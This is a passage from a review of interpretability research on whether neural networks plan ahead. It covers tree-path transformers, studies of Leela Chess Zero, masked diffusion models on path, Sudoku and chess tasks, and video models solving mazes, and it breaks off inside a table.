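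Nainani and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about code. The base version of Gemma-2-2B solved all 11 exercises on which the tuned version had improvised, but only 7 of the 13 on which the tuned version had planned. If the six failures had been spread at random among the 24 exercises, the chance of all six being in the planning group would be about 1.3%. However, the planning exercises may have been harder, and the comparison included only exercises that the tuned version could solve. Nainani and colleagues often found plans inside the base version too, including plans for the wrong token. On the exercise with the list of digits, the base version planned for "max", while the tuned version planned to sort.

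Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained their networks only on next-token prediction, with no post-training, so this objective alone can produce hidden states that contain information about later steps and unused routes. They did not test whether that information guides the next step. For ordinary text, the best evidence about predictive training comes from the base Gemma models, in which changing one hidden state at the line break can change which rhyme the model writes several words later.

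## Lookahead in networks trained to predict paths and chess moves

In the studies of couplets and code, researchers had to infer a language model's plan from what it went on to write. Planning is easier to study in graphs and board games because researchers know in advance which later steps a planner would consider. A tree has exactly one route from its root to a given leaf, and a chess engine can work out the best line of play from a position. Researchers can look for traces of the later steps in the model's hidden states, and can also change a single edge or piece so that the plan no longer works.

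### Climbing a tree from the goal

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) describes a small transformer trained only on next-token prediction. Each training text listed the edges of a random binary tree with 16 nodes, named a leaf as the goal and the root as the start, and ended with the path between them. The network had six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. Larger networks failed on the path-star task, and this one may have succeeded because random trees put some goals close to the start, as path-star graphs with arms of mixed lengths do.

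Suppose the edges include 3→8, 3→5, 8→14, 8→2 and 14→11. The goal is 11 and the path starts at 3, so the network has to choose between 8 and 5. It works backwards from the goal:

1. In the first layer, attention copies the start of each edge to the position of its end, so the position of 11 in the edge list now also records 14. Attention also copies the goal, 11, to the last position, where the network makes its prediction.
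2. In the second layer, the head at the last position finds the edge that ends in 11 and copies its start, 14.
3. In the third layer, the head finds the edge that ends in 14 and copies 8. Since 8 is a child of 3, the network writes 8.

Each layer after the first climbs one edge, so a six-layer network can climb at most five edges. To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced a head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the same height above the goal. If the head carries only the identity of that node, the swap should not change the prediction. The network kept close to 100% of its performance on paths of up to five edges. Unlike ordinary patching, which shows only that a hidden state affects the prediction, this test also checks what the state represents.

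On longer paths, the network also runs the same climb from other nodes, using positions in the prompt that hold nothing it needs, such as commas, and then joins the fragments. When Brinkmann and colleagues swapped in fragments from another tree, performance didn't change on paths of up to four edges and hardly changed at five, but it fell on longer ones. The network also has a fallback that doesn't use the goal. Its last two layers raise the scores of the current node's non-leaf children, which are good guesses when the goal is still many steps away.

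The climb is a clear case of lookahead because the goal determines the first step. It isn't search, though, because each node in a tree has at most one parent, so the climb never reaches a fork. The detailed analysis covers only prompts that list the edges from the leaves up to the root.

The depth limit applies to a single pass through the network, and longer written reasoning can take the place of extra layers. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that even a one-layer transformer can learn to find paths in trees if it first writes out the route from the goal to the root and then reverses it.

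### What Leela learns to predict

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source chess engine that combines a neural network with a search program. The studies below mostly examine the network alone, which receives a position and gives every legal move a probability in one pass. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and about 100 million parameters. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token and has no causal mask. To score a move, it combines the final hidden states of the squares where the piece starts and lands.

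Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe the training target exactly. The training games come from self-play, in which the engine chooses each move with Monte Carlo tree search. Starting from the current position, the search repeatedly follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √(total visits) / (1 + N(a))

Here Q(a) is the average evaluation of the positions examined after move a, P(a) is the network's probability for the move, N(a) is how many times the search has visited it, and c is a factor that grows slowly. The first term favours moves that have turned out well, and the second favours moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. When the search reaches a new position, the network estimates the game's result from there, and the search averages this estimate into Q for every move that led to the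 position. The search therefore visits good moves most often.

The network then learns to predict each move's share of the visits, π(a), by minimising the cross-entropy

loss = − Σₐ π(a) log p(a), with π(a) = N(a) / total visits

where p(a) is the network's probability for the move. This is the next-token loss with a distribution in place of a single true token, so it is lowest when the network's probabilities match the shares of visits. The network learns to predict, in one pass, what a planner concluded after examining many positions.

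The training data introduces the goal of winning. A second output of the network learns to predict the results of games, and the search uses these predictions to choose moves. Most of these studies examine a version trained on games that an earlier network played using search. Each network is trained to predict, but the whole cycle of play and training is reinforcement learning that favours winning moves, much like repeatedly training a model on the games it won.

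### Traces of a later move

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tests whether this network looks ahead. The paper counts each player's turn as one move, so the third move is the first player's second turn. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and a white rook moves to h4 and gives checkmate. Giving up the knight makes sense only because of the rook move.

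The test positions came from 900,000 puzzles on the chess website Lichess, filtered to remove those that might be solved by simple pattern matching. A puzzle was kept only if a tiny Leela network with 390,000 parameters gave each of the player's correct moves a probability of at most 10%, while Leela itself gave each of them at least 50%. The tiny network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%. About 22,500 puzzles passed. The results therefore describe hard positions that Leela solves and in which the opponent has little choice. In 83% of these positions, compared with 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece.

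For activation patching, Jenner and colleagues chose a small change to each puzzle, such as removing a pawn, that ruined the winning move in Leela's evaluation but barely changed the tiny network's output. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle, replaced its hidden state for one square in one layer with the corresponding state from the altered puzzle, and measured how far the correct move's log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), fell.

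The altered square mattered most in the early layers and the first move's landing square mattered most in the late layers, as one would expect in any network. In the middle layers, the third move's landing square (h4 in the example) mattered most. Patching that square in layer 10 lowered the log-odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle lowered them by only 0.55 on average.

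One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. Jenner and colleagues set the one attention weight linking these two squares to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, and the log-odds fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Setting the head's 4,095 other weights to zero had much less effect. Other heads attend from a square to the squares that a particular type of piece, such as a knight, could reach from it. On puzzles that continue beyond the third move, they blocked the heads for the piece making the third move from reading the square it lands on. The log-odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles, whereas blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network seems to work out what the piece could do from its new square.

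They also trained a probe that takes the square where the first move lands and predicts where the third move lands. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of Leela with random weights.

Together, these results meet the definition of lookahead, since the network represents a later move and uses it to choose an earlier one. The effects were generally weaker when the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move. In those puzzles, the single attention weight mattered less than the rest of its head. Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play per puzzle, so they didn't test for search.

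### Longer lines and alternatives

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, sorting puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The fifth move's landing square mattered most when the opponent had just captured the piece that made the third move, and least when the fifth move was a capture on the square of the opponent's reply. The third move showed the same ordering, and the head in layer 12 also carried information back from the fifth move. Cruz suggests that the network applies similar mechanisms at different distances. The seventh move seems to be near the limit, because patching its landing square had only a small effect and a probe identified the move only slightly more often than in a random network.

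Cruz also tested how Leela handles alternative lines, using 609 puzzles in which it gave two first moves at least 30% probability each and assigned high probability to particular continuations of both lines. Patching the third-move square of one line often raised the odds of the other line's first move. This is the best evidence for search in Leela, because a network that chose between lines by where they lead would behave this way. But the probabilities of all moves add up to 1, so lowering the probability of one first move raises the probability of the others. Leela may evaluate each line separately and compare them only when it converts scores into probabilities.

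*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in a newer Leela network. They decomposed both its attention and its perceptrons into sparse features and traced which features affected each candidate move. The computations for different moves ran largely in parallel. Scoring a few short lines in parallel and picking the best could count as a simple search, though it would be far from a tree search, which uses what it has found so far to decide where to look next. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

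### Correct moves that the network abandons

Even a working lookahead mechanism doesn't guarantee the right move. Sandmann and colleagues used a version of the logit lens to read Leela's preferred move after every layer. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first after a middle layer but not in the final output. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. In 45.6% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct line ends in checkmate.

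The middle layers might have found these moves by luck, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the lookahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect. Removing the single attention weight in layer 12 again lowered the correct move's log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Lookahead was therefore still contributing to the correct move, but something else outweighed it. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last attention step, so the final perceptron displaced it.

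The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe moves. They measured properties such as king safety and threats with the hand-written formulas of an older version of the chess engine Stockfish, and found that the late layers increasingly favour safer moves. When they steered the network after layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering made the network solve 519 puzzles it had previously failed and fail 129 it had previously solved.

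This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the errors, but weaker evidence that steering uncovers answers lookahead had already found. The solutions are mostly sacrifices, checks and captures, so a push towards aggressive play could make them more likely even without lookahead. With steering, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that it had got wrong at every layer.

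The training objective isn't the cause of these errors, because an ideal predictor would have played the correct move. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to that move. A real network has limited capacity and learns from ordinary games, where giving up a piece is usually a mistake. Shifting probability towards safe moves in the last layers could therefore lower the average loss even if it leads the network to the wrong move in these positions.

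A network's output combines many computations, and finding one of them doesn't reveal how much the others affect the output. In thousands of puzzles, Leela fails to find a checkmate two moves away, which someone who knew only about its lookahead mechanism would not expect. Lin, Jin and colleagues describe an even simpler failure in the newer network. White could give checkmate at once with the queen, but the network gave that move only 28.8% and preferred a pawn capture at 35.8%. They trace the error to features that give too much weight to defence.

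### Learning from an engine's evaluations

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a chess transformer to predict the output of another planner, Stockfish 16. They had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in positions from 10 million human games, which gave 15.3 billion examples. The network receives a position and one candidate move, and predicts which of 128 ranges contains Stockfish's estimate. To play, a program runs the network on every legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of winning. The largest version has 270 million parameters and reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess.

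Ruoss and colleagues also compared it with other players on 10,000 puzzles and in a tournament. The Elo ratings are comparable only within the tournament.

| Player | Searches while playing | Puzzles solved | Tournament rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained on Stockfish's estimates | No | 95.4% | 2299 |
| Leela, move probabilities only | No | 88.6% | 2292 |
| Leela with 400 search simulations | Yes | 99.6% | 2858 |
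| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per move | Yes | 99.8% | 2711 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | No | 66.5% | Did not play |

Memorisation can't explain the transformer's score, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appear in its training data. The result for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI language model, is also notable because it learned mainly from predicting text. But its input included the full record of each game, and the experiment doesn't show how it found its moves.

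Leela with search is rated 566 Elo points higher than Leela playing from its move probabilities alone. By the usual Elo formula, a player that far behind scores about 4% of the available points. If the network could fully reproduce the search it learned to predict, adding search would help much less.

If a network looks ahead one step per layer, depth should matter more than size alone. Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers while holding the number of parameters fixed. Accuracy on puzzles was 54.7% with two layers, 40.5% with four, 79.5% with eight, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. Depth helps up to a point, but deeper networks can also build more complex patterns, so this doesn't show that the layers simulate moves.

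The network sometimes failed to finish games it was winning. In one position it could force checkmate in three moves, but it started a line that took five. Because it has no record of its earlier choices, it may switch between winning lines without completing any of them. Part of the cause is the training data, in which Ruoss and colleagues labelled every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, however long it took. Still, the example shows how a player can choose excellent moves without following a plan from one move to the next.

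### A contrast from reward training

The best evidence of search inside a network comes from agents that learned from rewards to play Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, partly reverse-engineered a recurrent network of the kind that Bush and colleagues probed. Its hidden state contains a grid for each direction, whose active squares mark where the network will push a box that way. Learned weights extend these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, one square at a time. If a route runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last steps, so an alternative can emerge. Where routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. Preventing these grids from storing information between moves cut the solve rate by 57.6%, whereas doing the same to the hidden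 state's other grids cut it by 10.5%. Bush and colleagues also found that making the agent wait before acting improved its plans. The network builds competing routes, rejects some that fail and acts on the result, which is much closer to search than anything found in Leela. Reward training may not be the reason, though, because this network can carry a plan from one move to the next and keep working on it, which Leela's network can't do.

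### Search, fixed-depth lookahead or learned patterns

The tree network uses both lookahead and learned patterns. Its lookahead is a backward climb that works on trees it has never seen, up to a depth set by the number of layers. Its rule about leaves is a learned pattern that doesn't use the goal.

Leela is harder to classify. Patterns tied to the current position could produce many good moves, and may explain most of its play in quiet positions, which these studies deliberately left out. But they don't easily explain why the landing square of a move two turns away matters so much, or why one attention weight between that square and the landing square of the first move can determine which move Leela chooses. Lookahead explains both. It reaches about five moves reliably and perhaps seven, counting both players' turns, and its strength depends on the pattern of captures. Lookahead and pattern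 matching are therefore less distinct than the debate often assumes, since a mechanism can depend on patterns in this way and still compute the consequences of a later move.

The evidence for search is weaker. Leela's network can represent two lines at once, but nobody has found a step that uses the evaluation of one line to decide which to examine next. A network with a fixed number of layers also can't spend longer on a harder position, whereas Leela's search program can. The network most likely follows a few short lines in parallel and combines the results with many learned preferences, which sometimes outweigh those results. Nobody has run the same tests on the transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained, although Jenner and colleagues suggest that it may look ahead in a similar way.

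Predictive training can therefore produce lookahead, at least when lookahead helps predict the training data. In all these cases, the data contained answers computed in advance: the correct path for every tree, the search's visits for every chess position, or Stockfish's estimate for every move. Ordinary text also contains the results of people's planning, but it mixes them with much that took no planning and seldom identifies the best continuation.

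## Planning in masked diffusion language models

In a path-star graph, a next-token predictor has to choose the first step of the path before writing the rest. A masked diffusion model can use every position at once and fill them in any order, so it can write the end of the path before the beginning. It also trains on paths with the beginning hidden and the end visible.

In the earlier example, where the correct path is 12, 44, 9, 16, 38, a next-token predictor must do three backward lookups inside the network before it can write 44. A masked diffusion model can copy 38 into the last position, find the edge that ends in 38 and write 16, and then find 9 and 44 the same way. It still needs three lookups, but it can do one per step and write down each result.

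### Matched models on star graphs

Itamar Trainin and colleagues tested whether models do this in *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*. They trained an autoregressive transformer and a diffusion transformer, both with the same 12-layer design and about 21.5 million parameters. Each trained on new random graphs until it wrote more than 95% of test paths correctly at ten checks in a row or had seen 50 million graphs.

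As the graphs grew, the number of examples needed rose much more steeply for the autoregressive model than for the diffusion model. With two arms of ten nodes, the autoregressive model had not converged by the cap of 50 million examples, whereas the diffusion model learned graphs with two arms of 20 nodes. Larger autoregressive models learned sooner, but still needed more examples than the diffusion model. Because of the cap, we don't know how many examples the autoregressive model would have needed on the hardest graphs.

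The autoregressive model learned many of the smaller graphs, which Bachmann and Nagarajan's networks had failed to do with 200,000 examples. But even after 50 million graphs, it failed to converge unless training also scored it on predicting the list of edges. Predicting edges may teach a network to keep track of which nodes connect, but Trainin and colleagues leave the explanation open.

They then recorded the order in which the diffusion model revealed its tokens on 20,000 test graphs. The model worked from the goal back to the start, although nobody had programmed that order. On graphs with a junction near each end, where the prompt named a node in the middle of the path, it worked outwards from the middle. This strategy requires the model to be able to fill in any position, but diffusion models usually generate long texts one block at a time. When the researchers split a ten-node path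 into two blocks, the model filled the first block forwards and the second mostly backwards.

### Why the gap closes

Three variants of the task changed what the models had to learn.

| Task | What the model writes | Who faces the hard choice | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The path from start to goal | Only the autoregressive model | Many more for the autoregressive model |
| Reversed path | The path from goal to start | Neither | About the same |
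| First choice only | Only the node after the start | Both | About the same |
| Hinted | The path, with its first two nodes given | Neither | About the same |

The third row is the most informative. If the diffusion model can't write the later nodes first, it has to trace the whole arm inside the network, and its advantage disappears. The advantage also disappears when the autoregressive model is allowed to write the path backwards, because both models then need only single lookups. The original gap therefore exists because the autoregressive model has to learn a long chain of lookups, while the diffusion model can manage with one lookup at a time.

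The training curves fit this account. The diffusion model's accuracy rose in a single jump. The autoregressive model's accuracy jumped at the same point, plateaued for a long time and then jumped again. Trainin and colleagues suggest that both models learn the single lookup at the first jump, which is all the diffusion model needs, while the autoregressive model still has to learn to chain lookups.

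Another test varied how many tokens the diffusion model revealed per step on graphs with two arms of 20 nodes. Its average accuracy per position was 99.96% with one token per step and 99.57% with two, but fell to 75.55% with four and 35.55% with eight. With eight, accuracy in the middle of the path was about 4%, not much better than picking one of the graph's 39 nodes at random. The model can follow a link or two in one step but can't reliably follow many.

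Trainin and colleagues conclude that the diffusion model "did not actually learn to lookahead". This needs qualifying, because the model does use later nodes to determine earlier ones. But it writes the later nodes first, so no hidden state has to contain a plan for the whole path. The gain on star graphs comes from avoiding lookahead inside the network, much as a language model can avoid it by writing out its reasoning. The gain also depends on the task having an easy end to start from, which many real problems may not have.

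### Full-size models

Trainin and colleagues also compared released diffusion models (Dream-7B and DiffusionGemma) with autoregressive ones (Gemma 4 and two Qwen models) on Countdown number puzzles, 100 Sudokus and planning trips between cities. The diffusion models did better on Countdown and Sudoku. On trip planning, Dream-7B was competitive, but DiffusionGemma did much worse than the others, largely because the scoring program couldn't parse its answers.

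This comparison can't isolate the effect of diffusion, since the models also differ in size, training data, post-training and how they generate text. For example, the Gemma models were instruction-tuned, but Qwen2.5-7B was not. Both diffusion models were also built from autoregressive ones, so any advantage could come partly from the additional training. Trainin and colleagues accept these limits and treat the results only as support for the overall pattern.

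### Earlier results on puzzles

The idea that diffusion helps with planning predates this explanation. In *Beyond Autoregression*, Ye, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained small models on individual puzzles. On Countdown with four numbers, an 85-million-parameter diffusion model solved 91.5% of problems, compared with 45.8% for an autoregressive model of the same size. On Sudoku, a 6-million-parameter diffusion model solved every test puzzle, while the autoregressive model solved 20.7%.

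The autoregressive model's errors on Countdown suggest that it committed too early. Given 16, 4, 40 and 51 and a target of 87, it wrote 51 − 40 = 11, then 16 × 4 = 64, then 11 + 64 = 87. The first two equations are correct but leave no way to reach 87, so the model wrote a false third equation, which Ye and colleagues call "the regretful compromise". Its arithmetic was wrong in 0.2% of first equations, 7.2% of second equations and 48.9% of third equations.

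They attribute the diffusion model's success mainly to how it is trained. During training, the model has to predict each difficult token many times with different neighbours visible, and some of those neighbours make the token easy to predict. Learning these easy cases then helps the model with the hard ones. Frydenlund's experiments suggest the same benefit, since hiding some of the earlier nodes made the path-star task learnable.

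Generation order seems to matter less on Countdown than on star graphs. The diffusion model still solved 85.6% of the four-number problems when it filled positions in random order, and about 75% when it filled every position in a single step. Both results are well above the autoregressive model's 45.8%. A single step leaves no order to use, so the network must work out much of the solution in one pass. It might be looking ahead or relying on good learned shortcuts, but nobody has examined its hidden states to find out.

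Kim, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best*, showed that learning to fill every pattern of gaps also has a drawback. On a ten-token sequence, a next-token predictor has ten prediction problems to learn, while a masked model has 5,120. Some of these can be very hard even when the data is simple. For example, a sequence might begin with random tokens and continue with facts about them, such as whether three particular tokens are all equal. Computing the facts from the tokens is easy, but recovering the tokens from some of the facts is a constraint puzzle. Kim and colleagues prove, assuming a conjecture from statistical physics, that at certain masking rates a substantial share of these puzzles cannot be solved by any efficient algorithm.

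A trained model can avoid many of the hard problems by choosing which position to fill next. One rule fills the position whose top candidate has the highest probability. Another fills the position with the largest margin between the probabilities of its top two candidates. If a Sudoku cell has a 50% chance of being 4 and a 48% chance of being 7, the first rule may fill it early because 50% is relatively high, but the margin rule leaves it for later because the two digits are almost equally likely.

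| Model and order | Sudoku | Harder Sudoku | Zebra logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked diffusion, random order | 6.88% | 3.62% | 76.9% |
| Masked diffusion, highest probability first | 18.51% | 9.44% | 98.5% |
| Masked diffusion, largest margin first | 89.49% | 49.88% | 98.3% |
| Autoregressive, no help with order | 9.73% | Not reported | 80.31% |
| Autoregressive, trained on a solving order | 87.18% | 32.57% | 91.17% |

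For each kind of puzzle, the first three rows use the same trained network, so changing only the order in which it fills in cells raises its Sudoku score from 7% to 89%. An autoregressive model with seven times as many parameters did almost as well on ordinary Sudokus after learning a solving order from its training data. Order therefore explains most of the diffusion model's advantage here. The diffusion model lost less accuracy on the harder puzzles, which need techniques absent from training or some trial and error. Ye and colleagues reported a perfect Sudoku score, but their puzzles were probably much easier, because their model had as many parameters as this diffusion model and used the highest-probability rule, which reached only 18.51% on the puzzles in this table.

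Ordinary text also has a natural order, which favours autoregressive models. Kim and colleagues found that even a masked diffusion model had a lower loss on text when they scored its predictions from left to right (3.17) than in random order (3.25).

### Predicting the rest of a chess game

In *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-million-parameter chess model, DiffuSearch, to fill in the best move together with the positions and moves that follow, using lines of play from the chess engine Stockfish. After training on 10,000 games, it chose Stockfish's move 41.3% of the time, compared with 22.1% for a transformer trained to predict only the next move and 27.4% for one that learned the same future lines autoregressively. In a tournament among the models, DiffuSearch was rated 1728, compared with 1186 for a transformer that used Monte Carlo tree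 search. That transformer was a weak opponent by the standards of chess engines because its search relied on evaluations from a network trained on the same small dataset.

The title's claim of implicit search goes further than the evidence. Ye and colleagues replaced the future moves in the training data with random legal ones, while keeping the positions those moves led to. DiffuSearch still chose Stockfish's move 39.5% of the time, so about nine-tenths of the improvement didn't depend on seeing good future play. When the positions were random as well, the improvement almost vanished. The model seems to benefit mostly from learning a world model of how moves change the board. Its predicted lines also quickly became unreliable, with the first move almost always legal but the fourth legal only about half the time. They don't show that the network compares several lines and chooses among them,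 as search would require.

### Borrowed plans

LLaDA, a masked diffusion model, gains substantially from plans written by another model, which suggests that masked diffusion models are not generally good at planning. In *Think First, Diffuse Fast*, St Sauver (2026) gave LLaDA plans of about 100 tokens written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, an autoregressive model. LLaDA's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, rose from 75.6% to 87.2%. The same plans raised the accuracy of an autoregressive Llama model of similar size from 82.0% to 87.7%. Plans that LLaDA wrote for itself made no significant difference, and plans from two small Llama models lowered its accuracy.

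St Sauver attributes LLaDA's larger gain to a coordination problem. An autoregressive model can build each step of a solution on the steps before it, while a diffusion model starts with every position blank and has to keep distant parts consistent as it fills them in. A plan gives all the positions a shared guide. LLaDA does seem to follow the plan, since plans with the wrong strategy cut its accuracy to 59.3%, while plans with the right strategy but altered numbers left it at 74.5%.

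Claude is also a much stronger model than LLaDA, so some of the gain must come from better mathematics. St Sauver partly controlled for LLaDA's lower starting point by compressing the Llama model until it scored 73.2% without plans. The compressed model gained 7.1 points from the plans, still fewer than LLaDA's 11.6. But the two full-size models gained equally on Countdown, where both went from 19.1% to 31.2%, and about equally on a set of harder mathematics problems. Plans gave LLaDA little or no help with small Sudokus. The equal starting scores on Countdown also suggest that the large advantage of specialised diffusion models doesn't automatically carry over to general ones.

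In *Planner and Executor*, Berrayana, Heakl and colleagues (2025) had one model plan and another write the answer. Pairs usually did better when an autoregressive model planned and a diffusion model answered than the reverse. On one set of easy mathematics problems, LLaDA and a small Llama model solved 73.0% when Llama planned and 53.5% when LLaDA did. LLaDA may do worse as a planner partly because its written plans lose useful information that its hidden states contain. When it instead passed those states to Llama through a small trained network, accuracy on the hardest set rose from 27% to 54%. However, the network had trained on similar problems and their answers, so, like a probe, it may have learned to solve part of the task itself.

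### Parts that do not fit together

The coordination problem is worst when a model reveals many tokens at once, because it can then write combinations like "San York". This limits how much time a diffusion model can save by working in parallel. *Planned Diffusion* (Israel, Jin and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by having one model first write a short plan autoregressively, giving a topic and a length for each part of the answer, and then fill in all the parts at the same time by diffusion. On general instructions, this was 1.27 times as fast as autoregressive generation, and a judging model chose its answers 49.2% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. In a version with less training, removing the topics from the plan cut this figure from 46.7% to 23.3%, so the model apparently needs to set out what each part will cover before filling them in. Ordinary diffusion with one step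 per token scored higher than planned diffusion, at 52.6%, but took 25 times as long as autoregressive generation.

Diffusion may be more useful for proposing options than for working out how they fit together. *DiG-Plan* (Li and Zhang, 2026) studies tasks in which a model has to choose software tools and decide which must run before which. In a small controlled experiment, a masked diffusion model and an autoregressive model did about equally well on a single attempt, but ten attempts together included 94% of the required tools for the diffusion model and 32% for the autoregressive model. This comparison is probably unfair because the autoregressive model's ten attempts may have been identical. The results label it "greedy", and its best attempt scored exactly the same as its first. A test on a benchmark of realistic tasks, which also varied the autoregressive model's sampling settings,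 found a smaller advantage, with the best attempt scoring 0.787 for diffusion and 0.735 for the autoregressive model. Even in the paper's full system, the diffusion model only proposes sets of tools. An autoregressive model then works out the dependencies between them, and a separate scoring function picks one of the finished plans.

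## When image, video and trajectory denoisers settle on a plan

A masked diffusion model usually keeps a token once it has revealed it, but image and video denoisers adjust the whole output at every step. Nothing in their procedure marks when it becomes certain that a picture will show a cat, so researchers have to find that point by experiment.

### From coarse to fine

In *Critical windows*, Li and Chen (2024) analyse a test that adds noise to a picture, such as one of a brown cat, and then denoises it. With a little noise, the same cat comes back with small changes. With more, the result is still a cat but perhaps not a brown one, and with much more it may be a dog. A critical window is a narrow range of noise levels in which a feature such as the animal's colour or species emerges. Li and Chen prove that, for data arranged in clusters within clusters, an ideal sampler settles the broad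 cluster first and then the narrower ones inside it.

Real image models show a similar order. In *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models*, Handke, Stančević and colleagues (2026) gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 pairs of prompts, such as "a wooden chair" with and without blue walls. They then estimated how well the noisy image revealed which prompt had produced it at each noise level. The wall colour became clear early, at high noise, while a cat or a window became clear later.

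In *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024) predict the noise level at which an image's class is settled when there are two possible classes, such as pandas and seashores. To test this, they stop the sampler partway, copy the noisy image and finish both copies with independent random noise. If they copy the image at high noise, the copies end in the same class half the time, as expected by chance. At low noise, they always do. The theory predicts that the change happens when the variance of the noise, σ², is about equal to Λ, the variance of the data in the direction in which they vary most. In the earlier example with the numbers −1 and +1, Λ is 1, so the switch comes at σ = 1. For two classes of small CIFAR-10 photographs, Λ is 16.7, so the switch should come near σ = 4. Biroli and colleagues trained models on five image datasets, and in each one agreement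 between the copies rose from 50% to 100% around the predicted level.

Raya and Ambrogioni (2023) explain in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models* that random fluctuations matter most near this switch, because the sampler counteracts earlier and later ones. In their experiments, skipping the noisiest steps and starting from plain random noise at a lower noise level left image quality about the same up to a threshold, after which it fell sharply.

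A denoiser can settle on an outcome without planning. *Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) proves that critical windows, the steps in which an outcome becomes likely, arise in any sampler that gradually recovers information, including language models. If someone cuts off the end of a story about a cat and a model writes a new ending, it will probably still mention the cat, unless the cut also removed the cat's first appearance. A critical window doesn't show whether the model considered other outcomes.

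### Routes through video mazes

A maze makes the question more precise because it has right and wrong answers. Newman and colleagues mainly used Frozen Lake, a game in which an elf has to reach a gift without stepping into a lake. The video model receives a picture of the maze and a prompt, and generates a video about five seconds long.

To find the route before the video was finished, researchers decoded the model's estimate of the clean video at each step. For every cell of the maze, they counted the pixels that differed from the background across all the frames, which gave a map of where something moved. They then compared this map with the one from the finished video, using a similarity score that equals 1 when the patterns are identical. On 4 × 4 mazes, the average score for Wan2.2-14B was 0.93 after five of its 40 steps and nearly 1 after ten. A second model, HunyuanVideo-1.5, takes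 only eight steps and also settled on a route within the first 10–15% of its schedule.

If the route is visible after five steps, finishing a video with a bad route wastes computation. Newman and colleagues therefore wrote a program that scores early routes, rewarding progress towards the gift and penalising time spent in a lake. The computation needed for ten complete videos was enough to run 73 candidates for five steps each and finish only the best. The table compares this early selection with finishing all ten videos, using the same amount of computation. In both cases the program picked two finished videos, and a maze counted as solved if either was valid.

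| Maze size | Ten complete videos | Early selection |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 86.8% | 98.7% |
| 6 × 6 | 43.6% | 55.1% |
| 8 × 8 | 22.1% | 33.8% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.9% | 19.7% |

Large mazes are hard mainly because their routes are long. Even with early selection, Wan2.2-14B was reliable only on routes of up to about nine moves, and it succeeded less than 10% of the time on routes of 13 or more. On 8 × 8 mazes, the correlation between route length and success was −0.81, whereas the share of lake cells made almost no difference.

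Newman and colleagues suspect the video is too short for the elf to walk a long route. They tried chaining, which starts each new video from the last frame of the previous one. On routes of 10 to 13 moves, success rose from 7.3% with complete videos to 16.4% with early selection and 67.3% with early selection and chaining, although chaining could use three times as much computation. The improvement fits their explanation, but it would also occur if the model could only work out short routes, because each new video starts closer to the gift.

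### Commitment without comparison

A route that appears early and never changes could result from planning, if the network compares several routes in its first denoising steps and keeps the best. Or the starting noise could happen to favour one route, which the network then draws in more detail.

The starting noise seems to select the route. Newman and colleagues added fresh noise to partly denoised videos and let the model continue. The new routes differed from the original by at most 25% on their measure, compared with 68% for videos that began from different noise. On 4 × 4 mazes, candidates chosen at random succeeded only 40.7% of the time. Different starting noise would lead to a valid route more often if the network reliably compared routes and kept the best.

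Their diagnostic mazes come close to testing whether a system finds another route when its usual one is blocked. The table gives the share of individual videos that solved each kind of maze.

| Maze | Moves needed | Videos that solved it |
|---|---|---|
| Gift very close, nothing in the way | 1–2 | 60% |
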